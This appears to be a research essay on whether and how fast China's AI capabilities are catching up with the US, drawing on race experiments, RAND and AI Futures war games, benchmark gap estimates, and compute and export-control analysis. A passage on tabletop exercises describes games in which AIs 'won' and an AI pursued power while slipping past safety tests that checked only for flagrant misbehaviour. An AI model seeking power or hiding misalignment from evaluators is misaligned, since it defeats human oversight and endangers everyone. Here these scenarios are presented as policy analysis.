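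The experiment gave no player a lead at the start and used the same rules for ending the race in every group, so it provides no evidence about the effects of early versus late arrival. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas the disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model harms everyone, so an opponent's recklessness did not endanger a player. A shared disaster might make players more careful, or each might rely on the other to be careful.

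Participants competed for £2 in a session of about 20 minutes. Their average age was 28, and 44% were from South Africa. Each played against one opponent, and the two could not talk, so they could reach an agreement only by copying each other's restraint. They also knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were, which AI developers do not.

### Earlier patent-race experiments

Economists have studied leads in the laboratory for longer, using patent races in which players invest in research and the first to finish wins. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a 1987 model of a race with several stages. Most of the model's predictions about how investment depends on the gap between players failed. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were a long way behind, and the race did not turn into something like a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players did invest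 more as they neared the end, as the model predicts, but investment rose with progress in general, so the tie may not have been the reason.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* describes an experiment that varied the starting lead and the distance to the target. Some pairs started level, and in others one player started ahead. On average, tied players put in the most effort, then leaders, then followers. Players who started behind were less likely to win.

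If AI developers behaved in the same way, the race would be most intense at parity, as the argument about timelines assumes. However, effort in these experiments means money spent on research, and a developer can spend more on both research and safety, at least until it runs out of people or computing power. The games also included no danger that players could reduce by going slower.

The same experiment included spillovers, in which players benefit from knowledge their rivals produced. Players who had received spillovers in the previous round invested significantly more. The parallel in AI is drafting, in which a developer follows close behind the leader and gains from its outputs, published ideas and falling costs. People usually worry that drafting shortens the lead. If the result carries over, drafting would also encourage developers to invest more, making the race faster as well as closer.

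### War games

In war games, people play officials or company leaders and can talk, bargain and change their minds, which none of these experiments allowed. But researchers give up control over the conditions, and a game that a group plays once cannot show what would have happened if the lead had been larger or smaller.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise at RAND, an American policy research institution. Participants played advisers to the US president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold it called AGI and wanted direct government support.

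All the participants faced the same Chinese program on the same 12-month schedule, but their advice depended heavily on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would require the government to cut short its usual procedures. Participants who worried more about losing to China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

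Few of the measures participants often proposed would have allowed more time for safety. They suggested more investment, looser energy regulation, and access for AI companies to sensitive or even classified government data. They also wanted the government to be able to verify both sides' technical claims, since they could not be sure how close China or the American company was to AGI. In the scenario, AGI was only months away and a rival was close, which created pressure to hurry. AGI arriving early does not prevent that pressure if the front-runner believes a rival is near.

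RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says RAND has run hundreds of exercises of this kind to prepare policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. The lessons reported in *Infinite Potential* concern what participants discussed and recommended. Since the participants were all on the American side, they could suggest an approach to China but could not negotiate one.

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players represent governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version after 30 events. The game's designers hoped role-play would help people imagine plausible futures, find the critical decisions and notice gaps in research. Facilitators have overseen 43 games over four years, and the lessons drawn from them rest on what the facilitators observed. This is a good way to find strategies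 that a mathematical model would miss, but it does not compare safety spending under long and short leads.

The clearest attempt to change the size of the lead is a written scenario rather than a game with players. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, had earlier published *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain dominates the American race. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The new scenario also departs from an ending of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and shuts it down. Because the scenario makes both changes at once, readers cannot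 attribute a different outcome to the smaller lead alone, and the outcome also reflects the writers' judgement.

Two tabletop exercises in the AI Futures series come closer to testing whether agreements are possible. In one, the players made the US government far more competent and more worried about catastrophe than they expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried country, while the other players behaved roughly as expected. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

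One participant in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more compute and more influence, so if talks failed it could expect to win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China was much worse off without a deal and would accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. But China could offer the United States very little, and even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support its proposal.

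On this account, a large lead makes an agreement harder when the leader is not worried about the danger. If superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, arrived later and China closed the gap in compute as a result, the United States would have more to lose from a failed negotiation, though China might also stop accepting whatever it was offered. The scenario began about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which gave China little time to catch up.

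The comparison is between only two games, and the AI's goals, which could be benign or hostile, were drawn separately for each. In the Chinese game, the AI sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehavior, which the AI would not have engaged in. A longer lead would have given those companies more time to run the same tests.

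In one exercise, missile strikes also destroyed data centers holding much of the world's compute. A month of chip production in Taiwan then equaled a much larger share of the remaining compute, so the advantage the United States had built over years depended far more on who received the next chips.

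## How large the lead is now and whether it has shrunk

Participants in the online race experiment could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were, but a real AI developer's lead has to be estimated from test scores. Common methods give answers ranging from a few weeks to nearly a year.

### From test scores to months

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, has published the most detailed estimate of the gap between the United States and China. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model released by then, finds the latest record-setting American model that it equals or beats, and counts the months since that American model came out. Scores within one point count as equal.

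Since 2023, every record-holder on the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Applying Epoch's method to its table of scores, which runs to December 2025, shows how the gap changed. The 14 months in the first row is the only gap that Epoch itself gives for a particular date.

| Date | Best Chinese model | American model it had matched | Gap |
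|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First to pass GPT-4 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 months |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 4 months |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated | o1 (December 2024) | 5 months |
| July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 4 months |
| End of 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 9 months |

The lead shrank most between May 2024 and January 2025. After that, it ranged from four to nine months, and it was wider at the end of 2025 than at the beginning. The lead falls when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows by a month every month until the next one, so estimates made just after a Chinese release tend to be low.

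Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day, the news site Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which noted that new systems from OpenAI and Anthropic could restore some of the lead. Kimi K3 ranked third in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

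The estimated lead also depends on which American model one counts from. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3, between o1-mini at 136.6 and o1 at 142.7. Epoch counts from o1-mini, the older of the two, which gives a lead of four months. Counting from o1, the first American model that did clearly better than R1, gives one month.

Older estimates are harder to compare. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that in 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China, some experts put American technology three years or more ahead. Those experts were judging technology in general, so the drop from three years to 14 months compares estimates of different things. In July 2026, a few days after Kimi K3 and a new Alibaba model appeared, Chow also wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba owns the newspaper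 he writes for.

### Measurements made in 2026

Two government bodies run their own tests of Chinese models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It placed the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro appeared to match American models that were two months old.

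CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the next leading Chinese model, from June, performed as well overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It did better in cybersecurity, matching Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers only cybersecurity. Researchers gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated corporate networks, some of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. They concluded that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The institute had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Both open-weight models in the new comparison were Chinese.

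*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) applies two indexes to Kimi K3 and finds very different gaps. The table lists these estimates.

| Chinese model | Source | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | CAISI | Five domains together | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI | Four domains together | 6 |
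| GLM-5.2 (June) | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | scaling01 | Preliminary score on Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 |

Estimates of the lead in general ability cluster around half a year. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a Tom's Hardware article from late November 2026, reports that Epoch judged GLM-5.3 to be six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the gap could grow to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and American companies were making their models harder to copy.

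The cyber results are the best evidence that the gap has narrowed recently, because UK AISI compared models over time with similar tests. However, it warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps made in April 2026 by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) soon provided a partial answer. On a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of writing exploits, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

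A four-month gap in June was therefore consistent with a large difference in ability in July, because the gap measures how long ago the Americans had the follower's current score, not how much they have improved since.

### Percentage points and months

Some of the most widely quoted figures measure the lead in performance rather than months. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from double digits in 2023. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, found a gap on the LiveBench benchmark of 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4.

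These figures can fall to almost nothing while the gap in months does not change, because test scores cannot go above 100%. CAISI models the chance that an AI with capability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

In this formula, the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^{\theta - \delta}$. A given advantage in capability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

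The gap between American and Chinese test scores can shrink even if China stays equally far behind in time. Suppose that China is always six months behind and that both countries' models improve steadily, so that their odds of solving a task on a certain test rise tenfold each year. The American odds are then always about 3.2 times the Chinese odds. When the Chinese model solves half the tasks, the American one solves 76%, a gap of 26 points. A year later the scores are 91% and 97%, and a year after that they are 99.0% and 99.7%, a gap of less than one point.

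The same pattern appears across CAISI's tests. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On three high school mathematics competitions, DeepSeek scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78% on a test of translating software tools from one programming language to another, and on a test of abstract reasoning DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%.

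Conversely, the measured gap widens when a benchmarking company adds harder tests. In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its index and American companies released stronger models. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Both changes widened the gap, so the increase does not show how much ground China lost.

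Measuring the lead in months also has a drawback, because a lead that stays the same in months can become a larger gap in what the models can do when progress speeds up. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, arrived. Models without reasoning improved by six points a year. A seven-month lead equals about eight points at the faster rate and three and a half at the slower one. The best Chinese model was a little over three points below the American record in January 2025 and almost nine points below it at the end of the year.

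Converting points to months can also go wrong within a single estimate. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have been an average of four months and eight points behind since January 2026, having earlier calculated three months and seven points. But at 14 points a year, eight points is seven months, and Epoch compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released about eight months apart. The open-weight figures also include some American models and cover a shorter period than Epoch's comparison of the two countries, so the difference between four months here and seven months there doesn't show that the gap has nearly halved.

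### Which way the estimates may be wrong

All these methods date a model by its public release, but American companies often finish their best models well before that. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its announcement on April 7, according to scaling01. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds two months to the American lead to account for this, because Chinese companies tend to release models soon after finishing them. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum exchange from spring 2026, the first writer argued that the gap was under two months based on public scores. Another replied that it was about six months based on unreleased models alone.

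This bias also affects the trend, because the measured gap shrinks when American companies hold models back for longer, even if the real gap stays the same. scaling01 suspects that this explains part of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up, since OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be delaying their strongest models under legal uncertainty. But one purpose of a lead is to give companies time for testing, so the weeks they spend testing a finished model have already used up part of the hidden lead.

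A second problem is that nearly every estimate looks backward, while in the argument about timelines, the lead is the time a rival will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models on Epoch's index and estimated that they would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. By the backward-looking method, Kimi K3 was only about five months behind. scaling01's forecast depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, which Epoch had not rated, and on the trend continuing.

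Developers might also tune their models to the tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, finds that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes do worse on unfamiliar tasks, though he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with their makers. CAISI's software tests give his view some support. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79% on a public test, but they scored 42% and 60% on a test with unpublished questions. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had claimed it was better at coding than the newer Opus 4.7. However, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were also far behind GPT-5.5 on a public cybersecurity test, so unfamiliar questions cannot be the only reason they trail.

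Developers outside China also report flattering numbers, though. SPAR (2026), a research program, compared 194 pairs of company-reported and independent scores and found the companies' figures five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test. DeepSeek's results were probably accurate, but it chose tests on which its model did well, whereas CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results. UK AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

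The gap also differs by subject. Kimi K3 was near the front on several coding tests, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. SPAR found that the measured gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. China is not necessarily closest in the subjects that matter most for danger.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, a research institute, thinks many people see China catching up because they lump the ability of its best models together with things like its electricity supply or the popularity of its open-weight models. On benchmarks of general ability, she writes, China is always months behind. Her explanation fits the mood in Washington better than it fits the disagreement among the indexes, since they all measure models.

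### The gap between companies

The leading company's lead over the next is much shorter than the American lead over China. The top model on Epoch's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Some of these changes were probably a company beating its own record. Epoch AI lists the first five record-holders since September 2024 as OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, so the record passed to another company in only two of those four changes. Google held it for 16 days.

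A new record also does not mean a secure lead. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, and 23 days later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap for roughly 70% of their length, so it is hard to say which model was better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, also from November, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August.

The number of developers near the frontier depends on the cutoff for "near". The table below uses the scores in Epoch's table and omits models Epoch had not rated. Ten points correspond to about nine months of progress at the recent rate.

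| Distance from the record | End of January 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points | OpenAI, DeepSeek | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Within 10 points | The above, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba | The above, xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek |

The wider group grew from five developers to seven in 11 months, and the closer group grew from two to three. CAISI had already seen a similar increase within China in November 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found more Chinese companies reaching the front of their domestic industry.

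The group of developers at or near the front grew again in 2026. At the end of 2025, Meta's best model in Epoch's table was 21 points behind the record. By September 2026, according to The Korea Times, four American developers had newer models that outranked Kimi K3: Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). With Google, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, about nine developers had models at or near the front at some point in the year. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from five teams to nine cuts the average gap between the top two by 40%.

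Anthropic could still be pulling away. scaling01 estimates that the company's score on Epoch's index was rising by 25 points a year in the summer of 2026, compared with about 14 for OpenAI. But without the estimated score for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18, and on the Artificial Analysis index the two companies' scores followed almost the same path.

### What the record says about the first premise

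By most measures, the American lead over China shrank between 2022 and January 2025, which fits the first premise. It has not clearly shrunk in the roughly 20 months since. The general gap has ranged from four to nine months, and the cyber gap has narrowed by about two or three months. If the pre-2025 trend had continued, China would have caught up by now.

The size of the remaining lead limits the argument. In the earlier illustration, a month of safety work at the critical moment was worth ten ordinary months. If the leader would have spent a seven-month lead entirely on safety and a delay wiped it out, the loss would equal 70 ordinary months. A delay of more than about six years would then be worth it even if it produced no agreement. With the 11-month lead in the forward-looking estimate, the break-even delay would be about nine years. For a company seven weeks ahead of a domestic competitor,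 it would be only about 16 months. The calculation includes only time for safety work, so it leaves out any harm from China taking the lead, which some people who make the argument fear most.

The record also covers less than three years of comparable scores, while those who worry about long timelines are thinking of delays of ten years or more. Extending present trends does not settle the question, because scaling01 projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's.

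## What would set the size of the lead in the 2030s

Extrapolating recent test scores gives conflicting estimates of the lead even for late 2027, so an estimate for the 2030s has to start from the causes of the lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the capability of Chinese models into two components. The homegrown component comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The rest comes from the United States, through channels such as smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and purchased training environments.

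A longer timeline gives China more years to build up its homegrown AI capabilities. What it can still get from the United States depends on American policy and on whether the United States still has more advanced AI to copy.

### What the compute advantage is worth

Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, told TIME that compute is arguably the biggest driver of AI progress at present. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, finds that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that the American labs should be about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a lead close to the seven months that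 Epoch AI measures.

The lead in years is again the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of yearly growth, but here growth means growth in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a sixteenfold advantage gives a 13-month lead, effective compute must be growing about 13-fold a year, faster than the three- to tenfold growth implied by Astral Codex Ten's figures. The same advantage would give a lead of 14 months at tenfold growth and about 30 months at threefold growth.

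Estimates of the ratio also vary, partly because they count different things. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts US compute at five times China's and expects China to be three to six months behind. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but China also uses many American chips, so the gap between the two countries' labs is smaller than that. The last column of the table applies the formula with 13-fold growth.

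| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Lead before drafting |
|---|---|---|
| National compute, AI Futures Project | 5 times | 7.5 months |
| National compute, Astral Codex Ten | 10 times | 11 months |
| Compute available to top labs, IFP | 16 times | 13 months |
| Production of AI compute, 80,000 Hours | 50 times | 18 months |

Although the highest ratio is ten times the lowest, the longest lead is only about two and a half times the shortest. At this growth rate, each halving of the American advantage shortens the lead by a little over three months.

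Analysts also disagree about whether the ratio is changing. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing, while the AI Futures Project expected the gap to stay the same size. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

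China could also narrow the gap without more chips. Both countries' compute is spread over many companies and uses, according to the AI Futures Project, which estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China concentrated its compute better than the United States did, it could catch up or even take the lead.

Suppose five American companies split a sixteenfold national compute advantage equally. Each would have about three times the compute of a single Chinese project that pooled all the country's compute, which would give it a lead of five and a half months before accounting for drafting. China could pool its compute on a short timeline as well as a long one, because a government can order companies to merge much faster than it can build a chip industry. The United States could respond by pooling its own compute.

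### How slower progress changes the lead

Advanced AI might arrive late because progress slows down, and slower progress would lengthen the lead that a given compute advantage provides. For example, if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year instead of the present 13-fold, which is half the speed on a logarithmic scale, China would take twice as long to close any given gap. The sixteenfold advantage would then give a lead of 26 months instead of 13. If China used the extra years to cut that advantage to fourfold, the lead would be 13 months again.

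| Yearly growth of effective compute | American advantage | Lead before drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 3.6-fold | 16 times | 26 months | 13 months |
| 3.6-fold | 8 times | 19.5 months | 10 months |
| 3.6-fold | 4 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 3.6-fold | 2 times | 6.5 months | 3 months |

A late arrival caused by slow progress thus pulls both ways. If growth slows to a fraction $s$ of its present speed, the lead shrinks only if the compute ratio falls below

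$$16^{\,s}.$$

At three-quarters of the present speed of progress, the lead shrinks only if the compute ratio falls below 8. The threshold is 4 at half speed and 2 at a quarter, and with equal compute there is no lead at any speed. The argument's first premise, that the lead shrinks as advanced AI arrives later, therefore holds only if China gains ground in compute faster than progress slows.

When AI progress is slow, the same gap in ability amounts to a longer lead in time, which helps mainly with precautions that take time rather than compute.

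The size of the lead also depends on why progress slows. If better algorithms become harder to find, effective compute grows more slowly in both countries, and the ratio between them need not change. But progress could also slow because investors stop paying for larger data centers. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan said that Chinese labs, especially startups, are short of compute and capital. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The American advantage therefore depends heavily on private money, and a slump in investment could set the United States back more than China, particularly if the Chinese government kept spending.

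### Chips and the factories that make them

The best evidence that the ratio will stay high is that China makes few AI chips. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Feith cites IFP's estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. IFP estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000. American output would be 43 to 111 times Huawei's.

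The gap in chip quality is also wide. Feith writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still trails the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

80,000 Hours attributes China's low output to two shortages. The first is lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced ones, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China can make decent chips with older machines, but not the best chips. The second shortage is the very fast memory that AI chips need. China cannot make enough of it, and the United States has banned its sale to China since December 2024. Huawei used Chinese memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips, relying on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for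 the rest.

China has also improved the connections between its chips, which need to exchange data quickly to train a large model. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's connections were more than ten times faster than the standard Huawei used with its Ascend 910C chip. Huawei has since built its own, much faster network, though it still has less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth and less software support. Faster connections don't help a company that can't get enough chips, however.

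None of these forecasts goes beyond 2027. To match American production by the end of 2035, Huawei's output would have to grow 52 to 69% a year faster than American output for nine years. If American production doubled every year, for example, Huawei's would have to slightly more than triple every year. Other Chinese chip designers could supply part of that growth, but they would depend on the same kinds of machines and memory.

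China's chip production can grow quickly in percentage terms at first because it starts from a small base. Sustaining that growth would later require chipmaking machines that China cannot buy and has not shown it can replace in quantity. Two or three more years before advanced AI arrives might not be enough for China to solve that problem, but ten might, and anyone who expects parity in the 2030s is mostly assuming that China will solve it. If China made all its own chips, it would also be harder to monitor under an agreement that relies on tracking chip sales.

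### Export controls and how long they last

China's compute now comes mostly from abroad. 80,000 Hours says that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fell just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in others, and one network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. The largest channel is renting chips in foreign data centers, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore.

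The United States began to restrict China's remote access to AI chips in November 2026. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, writes that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil will need American licenses for advanced chips. The rule also requires a license for chips going to a data center anywhere that would give companies headquartered in China, or owned from there, more compute than about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers must have a license within 90 days of the rule taking effect, or they risk export restrictions later.

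IFP had estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the same shares apply to China's leading labs, the formula gives a rough estimate of what the rule could achieve. Losing a quarter of their compute would raise the American compute advantage from 16 times to 21 times and add a little more than one month to the 13-month lead. Losing a third would add about two months. If China lost all its American chips, and with them two-thirds of its compute, the lead would grow by about five months.

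Early reports suggest the rule has had some effect. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that data centers in the region had spare capacity. But companies can be slow to adapt to new rules, and a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence about compute in 2035.

Enforcement has worked in some cases and failed in others. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require permits for chip exports, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

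American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, which the government never enforced and rescinded in November 2026. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. Neither administration will be in office in the 2030s, and it is hard to guess whether the next change will tighten or loosen the controls. A single decision that doubled the compute of Chinese labs would cut the lead by more than three months at the present growth rate, and by six and a half months at half that rate.

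Analysts disagree about what export controls have achieved. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that limits on Chinese compute helped produce the American lead. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that limits on chipmaking tool sales significantly slowed the growth of China's chip industry, while limits on chip sales did not prevent Chinese labs from building highly competitive models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls are a burden rather than an absolute barrier, and that they hurt the national industry as a whole more than any single training run.

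That distinction matters if advanced AI arrives late. A ban on chip sales raises the ratio immediately, but it also creates customers for Huawei. DeepSeek, for instance, is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and adapting its software to them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that selling more chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology, though Nvidia also stood to earn a great deal from those sales. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 gives his argument some support, because it suggests that Chinese officials also expect imports to hold back their industry. A ban on chipmaking tools works more slowly, but it prevents China from supplying those new customers. Chip sales probably matter more if advanced AI arrives in 2028, and chipmaking tools if it arrives in 2035.

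### Electricity, talent and data

Many Americans expect China to overtake the United States in AI because it has more electricity, engineers and data. Qian accepts some of the facts but argues that none of these advantages matters much for pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast AI advances.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, Qian writes, and the national total does not measure how much is available for AI. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but a shortage of advanced chips and memory would limit how much of that power AI could use.

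Her argument is convincing as long as chips are scarce. It weakens if the shortage ends, because China could then make up for poor chips by running many more of them. At that point electricity would become an important advantage, especially if American data centers were running short of power. So electricity could speed up the last part of China's catch-up but cannot start it.

Talent could move sooner. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the world's leading AI researchers earned their first degree at a Chinese university, and a growing number stay in China to work. Qian replies that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Chinese labs pay about an eighth of American salaries, and their lack of compute gives researchers less freedom to experiment.

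The figure of 87 covers people who had already moved to the United States, so it leaves out younger researchers who never left China. Qian thinks even a real loss of researchers would be too slow to change progress during the short period in which the United States might slow down. But a timeline that runs to 2035 is long enough for a new generation to train and choose where to work. Their choice would probably depend partly on compute, and China could become much more attractive if it solved its chip problem.

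On data, Qian notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and that China's largest platforms keep their material closed to outsiders. Labs in both countries therefore train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian also cites estimates from the research company SemiAnalysis that the basic training that uses this raw text fell from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. Later stages of training need specialized data, which Chinese labs still buy from others.

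### How much drafting is worth

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. This is close to the 13 months that IFP derives from compute, but the two figures are not independent, because ChinaTalk adds IFP's 6.5 months for distillation to the measured gap of about seven months. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, since a developer that waits can also buy training environments more cheaply and hear about techniques that others have already proven. With that extra benefit and the two months ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models, the gap without drafting would be more than 15 months.

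Other estimates of the effect are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. 80,000 Hours compares the benefit to having four times as many chips. This agrees with the formula, in which a fourfold gain turns a sixteenfold disadvantage into a fourfold one and halves the lead.

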